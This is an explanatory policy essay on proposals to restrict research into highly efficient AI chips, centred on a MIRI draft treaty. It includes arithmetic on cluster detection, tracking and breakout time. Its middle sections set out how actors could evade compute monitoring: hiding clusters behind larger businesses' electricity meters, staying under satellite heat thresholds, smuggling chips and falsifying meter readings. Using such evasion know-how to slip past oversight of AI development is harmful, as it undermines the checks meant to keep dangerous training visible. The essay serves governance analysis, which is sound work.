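# Restricting the Spread of Highly Efficient AI Chip Designs

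## What would it mean to restrict AI chip designs, and who proposes it?

AI chips are processors specialised for the matrix arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. The best known is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and people in the field measure a data centre's capacity in "H100-equivalents". Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of such chips working together, which makes them convenient for governments to monitor. Governing AI through its hardware is called compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for it at length.

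Most compute governance concerns who buys existing or upcoming chips, where the chips are and what they are running. A few proposals would intervene earlier by restricting knowledge of how to build better chips. Proponents worry about hardware that gives many times more computation per watt, per dollar or per unit of manufacturing effort than the chips on which current rules are based, because it would let more people train dangerous AI and make the training harder to notice. The most detailed proposal is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose staff believe superhuman AI could cause human extinction.

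### What there is to restrict

A chip takes several forms before anyone can plug it in, and different companies hold the information at each stage.

A chip design starts as an architecture, which specifies how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory sits beside them, which number formats they handle, and how data moves between parts of the chip. Much of this architectural work is public. University groups and chip companies present it at conferences, companies file patents on it, and Nvidia publishes white papers on its new chip generations because customers want to know what they are buying.

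Engineers then write the architecture as code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. This register-transfer-level (RTL) code describes how data moves through the circuit on each clock cycle. Teams test it thoroughly because mistakes found after manufacture are very expensive to fix, and *Open-source Hardware* (2016) notes that this testing often dominates the cost of the early design phase. The design company owns the RTL, except for blocks it licenses from others, and guards it much as software firms guard source code.

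Next, electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the code into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the connections between them. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) likens this step to compiling a program. The software can only use gates that the factory can make, so it maps the circuit onto libraries of standard cells. *AutoEDA* (2025) explains that these libraries come from the foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry supplies them in a process design kit. According to *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026), the kit also contains input and output circuits, ready-made memory blocks and the design rules that a layout must obey. Foundries release the kits for their advanced processes only to customers who sign nondisclosure agreements.

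More EDA software then places each gate on the silicon, distributes the clock signal and routes the wires. The result is a layout file, usually in a format called GDSII, which gives the geometry of the finished circuit. The design company runs a last round of checks and sends the file to the fab, the factory where technicians make masks from it and print the pattern onto wafers. A stolen layout file reveals the whole circuit, but it fits only one manufacturing process at one foundry, so a thief with a different factory would have to redo much of the work.

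Fabricating a chip requires a separate body of knowledge, made up of the recipes for hundreds of processing steps and the experience of the people who keep them working. Some of this knowledge belongs to the machine makers, above all ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Most leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory sold mainly by two or three companies. A packaging plant has to join the memory to the logic chip before anyone can test the result and put it in a server.

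Companies already keep most of the chain secret from the RTL onward, though nobody outside them can really measure how much. A legal restriction on design information would therefore change least at those stages and most at the architecture stage, where researchers publish. A trade secret is also weaker than a state secret, because its owner may sell, license or publish it whenever that is profitable, and intends to sell the chip in any case.

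### Three kinds of efficiency

Chip designers trade power, performance and area (PPA) against each other. For governance, it helps to sort improvements a little differently.

Computation per watt measures how much work a chip does for the electricity it uses. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. The chip draws up to 700 watts, which works out to roughly 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule of energy.

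Computation per dollar is the computing speed a buyer gets for each dollar spent on chips. Scher and colleagues put the cost of sixteen H100s in mid-2025 at around $500,000, or about $31,000 each, which comes to some 32 billion FLOP per second per dollar. This figure depends partly on Nvidia's profit margin, so it would rise if Nvidia took a smaller profit on each chip, even with no improvement in chip design.

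Ease of manufacture has no standard unit, but it can be judged by which generation of factory a chip needs, whether it needs EUV machines and HBM, and how many organisations in the world could make it. Fab costs also indicate how high the barrier is. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay Gwern Branwen first posted in 2012 and has kept adding to, collects figures ranging from about $1.5 billion for a fab in 1998 to $14–18 billion for a five-nanometre fab, a 2017 estimate by the head of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. TSMC made most of 2025's AI chips with its five-nanometre generation of technology.

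These kinds of efficiency can move in opposite directions. An operator who runs a chip at lower voltage and a slower clock gets more computation per joule but less per second, and so has to buy more chips. A design for an older factory might be far easier to make but still waste electricity. A rule against "more efficient" chips therefore needs to specify which kind of efficiency it covers, because each affects a different safeguard. Power draw helps inspectors find data centres, price limits who can afford a large cluster, and difficulty of manufacture keeps the number of factories to watch small.

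### Why regulators start with hardware

Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on four properties of compute. Large-scale compute is *detectable* because it is housed in big buildings that use a lot of power. They cite an estimate that in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres of the class that the largest cloud companies run, which probably have a power capacity above 100 megawatts. Compute is *excludable* because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. It is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and read their specifications. It also comes from a *concentrated supply chain*. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on ASML's machines, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors such as the H100.

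They then rate the other ingredients of AI on the same properties:

| Ingredient | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

A chip design is an idea or a file rather than hardware, so on most of these properties it is closer to the algorithms row than to the compute row. From the outside, a team designing a chip looks like any other office of engineers. Once somebody publishes an architecture, anyone can copy it for free, and Sastry and colleagues give the same reason for rating algorithms low on excludability. Only concentration carries over from compute to some degree, given Nvidia's share, although Google, Amazon, Huawei and others design their own AI chips.

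So restricting designs means giving up much of what made hardware attractive to regulators. But a design does nothing until a fab makes the chip, and fabs do have all four properties. Anyone proposing to control designs has to explain why controlling fabs would not be enough.

### Article VIII of the draft treaty

The MIRI draft does both. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is low by current standards; DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Any group of AI chips with more capacity than sixteen H100s would have to move into a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary*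 of the treaty compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Because this limit is based on total performance rather than the number of chips, a single future chip sixteen times as fast as an H100 would use up the whole allowance.

Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance", and names four categories. Two concern software, namely better methods for training general-purpose AI and methods for spreading training over many sites or getting around the FLOP limits. The other two concern chips: "Advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and "Design of more performant or more efficient AI chips".

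The Research Controls division of a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would sort this restricted research into two classes, *controlled* and *banned*. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the division for review, and they would have to prohibit and prevent banned research. They would also be barred from assisting banned research in any way, including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, or publishing it, providing controlled tools or chips, or facilitating collaboration. This list is broad so that it covers projects that cross borders, such as a company in one country employing someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

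The treaty text leaves fairly open how much chip design it would forbid. It does not assign the chip clauses to either class, so on its face a new AI chip might count as controlled research, which could go ahead under supervision. But the commentary that Scher and colleagues attach to the article describes it as banning research into more efficient AI chips. Every new chip generation is more efficient than the last in some respect, yet the clause names neither a reference chip nor a margin of improvement, although the treaty gives exact FLOP figures for training. The clause also doesn't specify whether efficiency means watts, dollars or something else. The drafters leave such questions to the Research Controls division, which could redraw the categories as technology changes, subject to a veto by the members of the treaty's governing council.

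They seem to have worked harder on the software clauses than on the chip clauses. If Anyone Builds It, the website for the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for such a treaty, has another version of Article VIII. Its software clauses are much broader than those in the full report, covering any research on AI paradigms beyond machine learning and any gain in the efficiency of frontier models. The full report's version exempts research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. The wording on chips is the same in both versions.

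The restriction applies to new designs and does not limit the supply of existing ones. Under Article VI of the treaty, factories could keep making AI chips, although the council could cap annual output. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication of the memory and logic through testing and packaging to its place in a declared data centre. Sales between member states would have a presumption of approval. So TSMC could keep producing chips of the H100's generation for years, but if the division chose a ban, Nvidia could not develop a successor. Scher and colleagues want this restriction because a data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity for the same performance and so be easier to hide.

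### How Article IX would check compliance

Under Article IX, each country has a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the restricted areas so they know what is restricted, punishes violations, and runs a secure channel for people who discover something restricted by accident. Such accidental discoveries could easily happen with chips, since a useful result might come out of photonics or materials science.

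The international part relies more on people than on machines. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. The Research Controls division would track where these researchers work and place auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. A neighbouring article adds protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

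Whether this can work depends on how many people there are to follow, which Scher and colleagues roughly estimate. For AI itself, they add up the contributors named in reports on six model families, including GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and get 2,708. They raise this to about 5,000 technical staff to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish such lists. The group that matters may be far smaller. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant compute budget to build a frontier model. For hardware, Scher and colleagues add up the employees of ten companies and round the total of 896,000 to about a million.

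The chip clauses may be more workable than the headline figures of five thousand people in AI and a million in hardware suggest, because the first figure covers only technical contributors and the second covers everyone on the payroll. Samsung (263,000) and Huawei (208,000) make up more than half of the hardware total, and both also sell phones and many other products. The hardware total also misses some relevant people, since the list has no figure for Google's chip team and leaves out the EDA companies. The drafters guess that the crucial hardware researchers may number only a few thousand, against hundreds for frontier AI. On that comparison, hardware has perhaps ten times as many people to watch, rather than two hundred times as many. Watching them would take a large programme, but not an unthinkable one. It might be harder to work out in advance who they are.

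Perhaps for this reason, the draft does not commit to monitoring hardware engineers. It says states could do so if they accept the extra cost, but suggests that monitoring semiconductor manufacturers may be cheaper, since a small group of rogue individuals would have trouble building its own fab. This is a good argument for the fabrication clause but a much weaker one for the design clause, because a design team needs engineers, computers and EDA licences, and doesn't need a fab until the end.

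Designing a competitive AI chip probably still takes a sizeable organisation, which interviews and employment records have a fair chance of turning up. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes an account of Intel's Pentium 4, a processor with 42 million transistors that occupied hundreds of engineers for five years. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, though many are in copies of the same blocks, and design software now does far more of the work. But a handful of people can come up with an architectural idea, and Article IX offers little way to detect them beyond interviews and the hope that somebody reports it. Scher and colleagues concede much the same about small efforts in AI research.

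### Milder measures

A ban on research is the strictest option. Several weaker measures would restrict some of the same information, and most of them have a precedent in another field. They are listed below, roughly from mildest to strictest.

Under **confidential notice to a government**, a company that expects a large jump in efficiency would tell officials before it announces or manufactures the chip. This withholds nothing from anyone, and it gives regulators time to adjust thresholds that assumed older hardware. Scher and colleagues recommend a version of this for AI developers, who would share important advances privately with the US government. In their staged path toward the treaty, the US and China would also exchange annual confidential reports on high-consequence AI systems and the hardware they run on. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, calls for mandatory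 reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. None of these proposals covers chips that are still being designed, but adding them would be a modest step.

**Delayed publication.** Authors hold a result back for a fixed time, or leave out details needed to reproduce it. Scher and colleagues suggest that national restrictions could begin with publication and funding, reasoning that most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. Scientists can also agree to limits among themselves, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Publication limits would burden academic groups, which may have only the paper to show for their work, more than chip companies, which would not have published their code anyway.

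A government could allow an efficient chip design to circulate only among people or firms it has cleared. US export law already works this way for some technology through the "deemed export" rule, which treats sharing it with a foreign person inside the country as an export that needs a licence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists a similar idea for AI models called structured access, in which a limited set of users gets controlled use of a potentially dangerous system. A rule for chips could let approved firms build the efficient design and sell it only into monitored data centres. This would preserve much of the economic benefit that an outright ban would forgo.

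**Secrecy orders** are government bans on disclosing particular inventions. In the US, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows them for patent applications with national security implications, and an order can stop the inventor from publishing or using the invention. Agencies have placed hundreds of these orders on cryptography patents. But the Act applies only to patent applications, so it doesn't cover what companies keep as trade secrets, which includes most of the detailed design of a chip.

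Under the first three measures, someone still builds the chip. A secrecy order may prevent that, but only for one invention at a time. The ban in Article VIII is meant to stop anyone from creating the design at all.

Another option is to control manufacturing, with hardly any restriction on information. Barnett and colleagues mention inspecting fabs to check that they make only authorised chip designs. A government could then let engineers invent and publish what they like, but refuse permission to manufacture their designs. This puts the control at the most concentrated point of the supply chain, where detection is easiest. It would fail if an ordinary or hidden factory could produce the new design, so it depends on the third kind of efficiency staying low.

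### Who else has argued for it, or against it

Few authors treat restrictions on chip-design research as a subject in its own right. The idea usually appears as a clause or a sentence in a larger plan.

The clearest proposal from outside MIRI comes from PauseAI (2024), a campaign group that wants a global halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. As a long-term policy, it says governments should consider slowing hardware advances by restricting lithography, chip design and new kinds of computing such as photonic chips and quantum computers. The group worries that it might one day be possible to train a superintelligence on consumer hardware. It doesn't explain how the hardware limits would work, but it also wants to stop the publication of algorithms, and there it cites government bans on illegal pornography as an example.

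MIRI's publications don't consistently call for restricting chip-design research. The catalogue of halting measures by Barnett and colleagues, published four months before the draft treaty, has a category for research, but it covers only AI algorithms and the people who work on them. Its chip measures concern factories: watching for new ones, controlling equipment and materials, and inspecting or shutting down existing ones. The catalogue also assesses three plans by other authors (*A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* and *Superintelligence Strategy*) against the same list, so chip-design research doesn't come up there either. Nine months after the draft treaty, Barnett describes a regime based on it, but the only examples of restricted research are general AI capabilities and distributed training (training spread over many small clusters). On hardware, the paper recommends keeping the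 supply chain concentrated. It calls a way of making AI chips without giant factories speculative and unlikely in the near term, since new semiconductor processes have taken decades to mature. If that is right, the most worrying efficient chips, those that don't need giant factories, are also the furthest off. MIRI doesn't appear to have dropped Article VIII, which its *Summary* of May 2026 restates with both chip clauses, but its staff don't seem to see design research as the main danger.

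The oldest discussion is Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law*, written when the worry was computer emulation of human brains. Moore's law is the long-run trend of ever more transistors on a chip, and the essay describes two ways to stop it. If all research ended, factories would find a few more savings in existing methods and then stop improving. If the factories were shut down but research continued, people could make chips only in tiny, expensive batches. Branwen thinks factories are the better target, since fewer than fourteen companies account for most of the world's chip manufacturing while many more do research and design. The essay considers only whether a slowdown is feasible. Branwen declines to argue that it would be desirable, saying that the case would have to be very solid and that slower economic growth leads to deaths.

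Like MIRI, Sastry and colleagues see that hardware progress limits compute governance, because each year a given level of AI capability takes less money and less conspicuous equipment, but they do not propose to stop that progress. They expect the most capable models to keep needing enormous compute as long as scaling pays off, so regulators can keep watching the frontier even as older capabilities spread, and society can use the lead time to build defences. They also doubt that exotic hardware would disrupt this approach soon, calling optical computing mostly speculative and quantum computers poorly suited to training. Their disagreement with MIRI is over whether danger lies in being ahead of everyone else or in reaching some fixed level of capability. If a model at a certain level is catastrophic whoever has it, watching the frontier only helps until cheap hardware reaches that level.

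They do discuss slowing AI by limiting the *number* of chips, either through a production quota or through a government reserve that buys advanced chips and releases them gradually. But they are wary even of this, noting that society rarely trusts policymakers with power over the pace of a whole technical field. Limiting the quality of chips would give policymakers at least as much power, and quality is harder to measure than quantity.

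Most explicit opposition is to compute controls in general. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that US export controls could backfire in the long run, and that further measures, such as monitoring features built into chips, would give adversaries more reason to develop their own computing ecosystem. The argument probably applies more strongly to design restrictions, at least if one country or bloc imposes them alone. A rival that could not see the best designs would have a strong reason to fund its own, and nobody outside would be following its progress. The MIRI draft is meant to avoid this by having the US and China sign first.

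## How could much more efficient chips be destabilising?

More efficient chips could cause trouble in three ways. They could make data centres easier to hide, which is the reason Scher and colleagues give for restricting them. They could also make large training runs affordable to more people, and they could be simple enough to make in unmonitored factories. Any of these would be destabilising if it let someone escape agreed limits, shortened the warning that others get, or gave rivals a reason to race or strike first. We can judge how serious each one is mostly by arithmetic.

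### A smaller cluster is easier to hide

Two formulas give the size of the cluster that a training run needs:

Chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Power = chips needed × watts per chip

A developer that wanted to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI treaty, in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would need roughly 29,000 H100s. An H100 has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. The share of its rated speed that it reaches in practice is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP over the 100 days. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw about 20 megawatts.

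A working site uses more than that, because servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and fans, and all of this hardware needs cooling. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the figure at about 1 kilowatt per H100 at the wall and 1.6 kilowatts with cooling. The table repeats the calculation for hypothetical chips that are 10 and 100 times as fast as an H100 at the same power.

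| Chip | Chips needed | Power of the chips | Power of the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 29,000 | 20 MW | 46 MW |
| 10 times as fast | 2,900 | 2 MW | 4.6 MW |
| 100 times as fast | 290 | 0.2 MW | 0.46 MW |

Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They say it is unclear how easy it would be to find one with 1,000, and that below 100 it may become quite difficult. On that scale, the H100 cluster is easy to find. The cluster with chips ten times as fast falls between fairly easy and unclear, and the one with chips a hundred times as fast is close to difficult.

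Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar view by considering what satellites can see, which is mostly cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which look odd beside a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100s, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. They also cite an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the differences in cooling equipment make the pattern believable.

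Because the sensors detect heat, how easily a site can be hidden depends on its chips' computation per watt. A chip that was ten times as fast and used ten times the power would let the site do the same computation with a tenth as many chips, but the site would give off just as much heat.

By the same arithmetic, a site under the 10-megawatt line could run about 10,000 H100s, which could perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Chips ten times as efficient would raise that to 3.5 × 10²⁶, and chips a hundred times as efficient would raise it to 3.5 × 10²⁷. Even the H100 figure is 35 times the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Satellites therefore could not enforce that limit today against a state that had the chips and wanted to hide them, and more efficient chips would let such a state exceed it by even more.

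### What electricity meters could catch

Where the authorities can read electricity meters, they can find much smaller sites. Parshall looked at clusters of sixteen H100s, the largest that the treaty leaves unmonitored. Each would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, day and night, as much as twenty American homes. Very few commercial buildings have such a steady load. Utilities already look for suspicious electricity use. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and BC Hydro in Canada cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by over 80%. Parshall estimates that the growers' sites drew 20–40 kilowatts each.

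Parshall thinks this broad result would still hold if chips became more efficient. That seems right for the chips now on sale, since a cluster of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips equivalent to sixteen H100s still needs about 15–18 kilowatts. But the result would not hold after a tenfold gain in efficiency, because a cluster with the same computing power would then draw 2.6 kilowatts, about as much as two homes and less than Sacramento's cut-off.

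A careful evader would put the cluster behind the electricity meter of a larger business, where only an inspection would find it. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask a sixteen-chip cluster. If inspectors visit a random fraction *f* of these sites and the evader has *k* clusters, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years needs about 131 clusters, so inspectors who visit a little over 2% of the sites in that time have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is about 2,650 inspections a year, compared with about 30,000 by the US workplace safety agency.

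Chips ten times as fast at the same power would cut the 131 clusters to about 13. Inspectors would then need about 24,000 visits a year, which is expensive but not absurd. With chips a hundred times as fast, the evader would need only one or two sites. Even if there were two, inspectors would have to visit more than three-quarters of all the possible hosts. Random inspection works because a large conspiracy can be exposed at any of its many sites, and more efficient chips reduce that number. Fewer sites also mean fewer technicians and electricians who might talk.

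All this assumes that the inspectors trust the meter readings. A government running the secret project itself could falsify them, and foreign inspectors would then have to rely on satellites, spies and defectors.

### Why a limit of sixteen H100s would still bind on paper

Scher and colleagues set the limit for unmonitored clusters at sixteen H100-equivalents partly because of how long training would take. At 8-bit precision, which doubles an H100's speed, and 50% utilisation, sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster could therefore reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, but would find it impractical to reach 10²⁴, which is prohibited. They mention eight as a possible lower limit, which would give more protection, but smaller clusters are harder to find and more people own them.

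Better chips don't loosen this limit, because it is set in terms of performance. Sixteen H100-equivalents would still take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, whichever chips were used. A limit on the number of chips or on megawatts would allow more computation as chips improved.

Much more efficient chips would make violations harder to detect. Breaking the limit today takes at least seventeen H100s, which together use as much power as a small row of houses. With the hypothetical hundredfold chip, it would take one card in a desktop computer. The rule would be just as clear, but enforcing it would require knowing who owned every such card.

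### Tracking chips instead of buildings

A good reply to much of this is that a government doesn't have to find a hidden data centre if it can stop chips from reaching one. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), argue for tracking chips rather than buildings. They think a state that had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000 and link the clusters for a single training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training worked with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade if such methods keep scaling. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), point out that whistleblower programmes and checks on the custody of each chip could still work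 when a developer splits a project into small clusters.

If tracking worked perfectly from the day a treaty began, efficient chips would do little to help anyone hide a cluster, because the only hidden chips would be old, power-hungry ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there might be around a million of these, out of some 20 million AI chips worldwide. The chips for a secret hyper-efficient cluster would have to come from a leak in the tracking system, a stock made before the treaty, or a factory the treaty didn't cover.

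Leaks are quite likely, and efficient chips make each one worse. To run the 10²⁶ FLOP example in secret, a smuggler would have to divert 29,000 H100s, but only 290 chips that were a hundred times as efficient. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already moved between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A treaty would have much stronger controls than today's export rules, but they would have to be very good to detect 290 missing chips.

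### Chips that an ordinary fab could make

Tracking is feasible because a few factories make most AI chips. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support the TSMC process used to make most of these chips. TSMC also dominates their packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or yield. They conclude that a secret fab couldn't produce frontier AI chips today.

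A design that performed well on an older manufacturing process, with ordinary memory, would undo this. Many more factories could make it, and they could operate openly, since a plant that makes car chips could pass AI chips off as car chips. Inspectors would also find the chips harder to recognise, because Scher and colleagues expect to identify AI chips partly by their large high-bandwidth memory.

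The draft treaty defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometre process or better, and AI chips as a subset of these. Read literally, this definition excludes a chip made on a 40-nanometre process, so the production rules would not cover it, though the separate limit on networked clusters might still apply. The treaty's technical body could propose a new definition to close this gap, but only after somebody noticed the design.

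However, chips from older factories are normally less energy-efficient. If such a chip needed ten times as much energy per operation as an H100, the example run would draw 200 megawatts for the chips alone, and a satellite could easily find the site. An easily made chip is therefore most dangerous if it is also efficient per watt, and it is hard to achieve both in one design. Koopmanschap and Barten add that even when a secret fab becomes possible, it will be larger and easier to spot than the data centres that use its chips. They expect efforts to find hidden data centres to fail before controls on factories do.

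### Better chips and better software multiply

The example so far has kept the training run at 10²⁶ FLOP, but developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. The power needed for a given capability is proportional to the FLOP required divided by the FLOP per joule, so it falls by a factor of about 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 a year.

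| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | Chip power with H100s | Chip power with improving chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 MW | 4.2 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 MW | 0.9 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.75 MW | 0.18 MW |

Software improvements account for most of the fall in the power needed. If software and chip efficiency both keep improving on trend, the power needed falls a hundredfold in about 2.9 years. If chip efficiency stopped improving but software continued, this would take 4.2 years, or about fifteen months longer. If software stopped improving but chips continued, it would take nearly ten years. Controls on chip design alone would therefore add little delay. They would matter more if research on algorithms had already been slowed, because hardware would then be the main source of further gains.

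Software progress alone would also require the treaty's cluster limit to keep falling. A limit of sixteen H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and less than one after three to guard against the same capability. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and say that monitoring them would be undesirable even if it were possible.

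They worry about sudden jumps as much as the trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. A sudden tenfold gain in chip efficiency would be a jump of similar size, but it would give more warning because chips take time to manufacture and install, while a software method can spread within hours.

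One drawback of slowing progress is that it makes longer training runs worthwhile, so an evader needs fewer chips. A developer shouldn't start a run so long that a later one, on better chips with better methods, would overtake it. Parshall uses a formula for the longest run worth starting, *T* = 1 ÷ (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ), where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates *T* is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed all three, it would be about two years. An evader could then spread the 10²⁶ FLOP run over two years and do it with about 4,000 H100s instead of 29,000, though inspectors would have longer to find the cluster.

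### Breakout time

Efficient chips could also be destabilising when nobody is hiding anything. Breakout time is the time an actor needs to build a prohibited capability after deciding to break the rules. It determines how long others have to respond with sanctions, sabotage or force. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world had scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose instead to leave chips in monitored data centres, accepting a shorter breakout time so that people could keep using existing AI.

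That time depends on which chips are in those data centres. On their assumptions, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days and would reach 10²⁶ in about 117 days. If the operator had lawfully replaced them with chips ten times as fast, the 10²⁶ run would take less than twelve days, and a government that expelled the inspectors could finish it before the other governments had agreed on a response.

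Restricting chip design is one way to prevent this, but capping the total performance each country may install would be more direct. The treaty's optional cap on annual chip production is meant to do this, but Article VI doesn't specify whether that cap applies to the number of chips or their total performance, and a cap on the number would fail as soon as chips got faster.

### A lower price admits more actors

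At about $31,000 each, the price given earlier, the 29,000 H100s in the example cost $900 million. If the faster chips sold for the same price, the bill would drop to $90 million with the tenfold chip and $9 million with the hundredfold chip. In practice the seller would charge more for a better chip, so the savings would be smaller, at least until competitors caught up.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyse what happens as training gets cheaper. They give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In a longer version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write the relationship as a formula:

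*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computation. The price-performance of hardware, *f*ₕ, determines how many operations that money buys, and algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, determines the performance *p* that the finished model gets from those operations. Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better software raises *f*ₐ.

An improvement in either has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, including for the leaders. The biggest investors therefore discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Smaller companies and eventually individuals reach the same capabilities later, but by then the leaders have advanced further. Leaders have also raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap.

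The model can be used to estimate how long a follower takes to catch up. Suppose a leader spends a thousand times as much as a follower and both budgets stay constant. Parshall's figures for current rates are that hardware price-performance grows by a factor of 1.37 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. At those rates, the follower matches the leader's present AI model after about five years. If hardware stopped improving, it would take a little over six years. A sudden tenfold fall in the cost of computation would shorten the five years by about twenty months.

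This lag gives society time to prepare, provided the leader keeps control of its model. If the leader publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run it without paying for the training, and the lag disappears regardless of how efficient chips become.

### Does it help that the leaders stay ahead?

The performance effect is the best reason not to worry much about efficient chips, and it supports Sastry and colleagues' view that monitoring the frontier is enough. How reassuring it is depends on the danger being considered.

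The leaders' advantage is a partial answer to misuse by late followers, such as criminals or terrorists who train their own model years after the leaders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models for defence, for instance to repair software flaws before weaker models find them. Leaders can also run many more copies. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. Their example is biology, where even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. They think governments should act early in such cases and may have to restrict the capability itself.

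Chip controls would not always help here either. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which one H100 at 40% utilisation can perform in three days. If a specialised biological model needing that much compute were dangerous, restricting the next generation of chips would not prevent its training, because the necessary hardware is already on sale.

When states are rivals, one state's lead can itself be destabilising. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state close to an overwhelming lead in AI would frighten its rivals, who might sabotage or attack its data centres before it was too late. They compare this to the early nuclear period, when the US seriously considered crippling China's weapons programme. They think the threat of sabotage already deters any one power from trying to dominate, and they want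 to keep that threat credible, partly through transparency about data centres.

Efficient chips could upset this in two ways. If only one side had them, its lead would grow quickly. If both sides had them, the balance of computing power might stay the same, but each could spread its projects over small sites that the other couldn't find or disable. Both sides would know this, so neither could be sure that the threat of sabotage still worked. The second problem arises even with perfectly equal access, which is the assumption Pilz and colleagues start from. Hendrycks and colleagues don't single out chip efficiency as a threat, so this reasoning extends their argument, but it follows fairly directly from the importance they give to detecting and disrupting rival projects.

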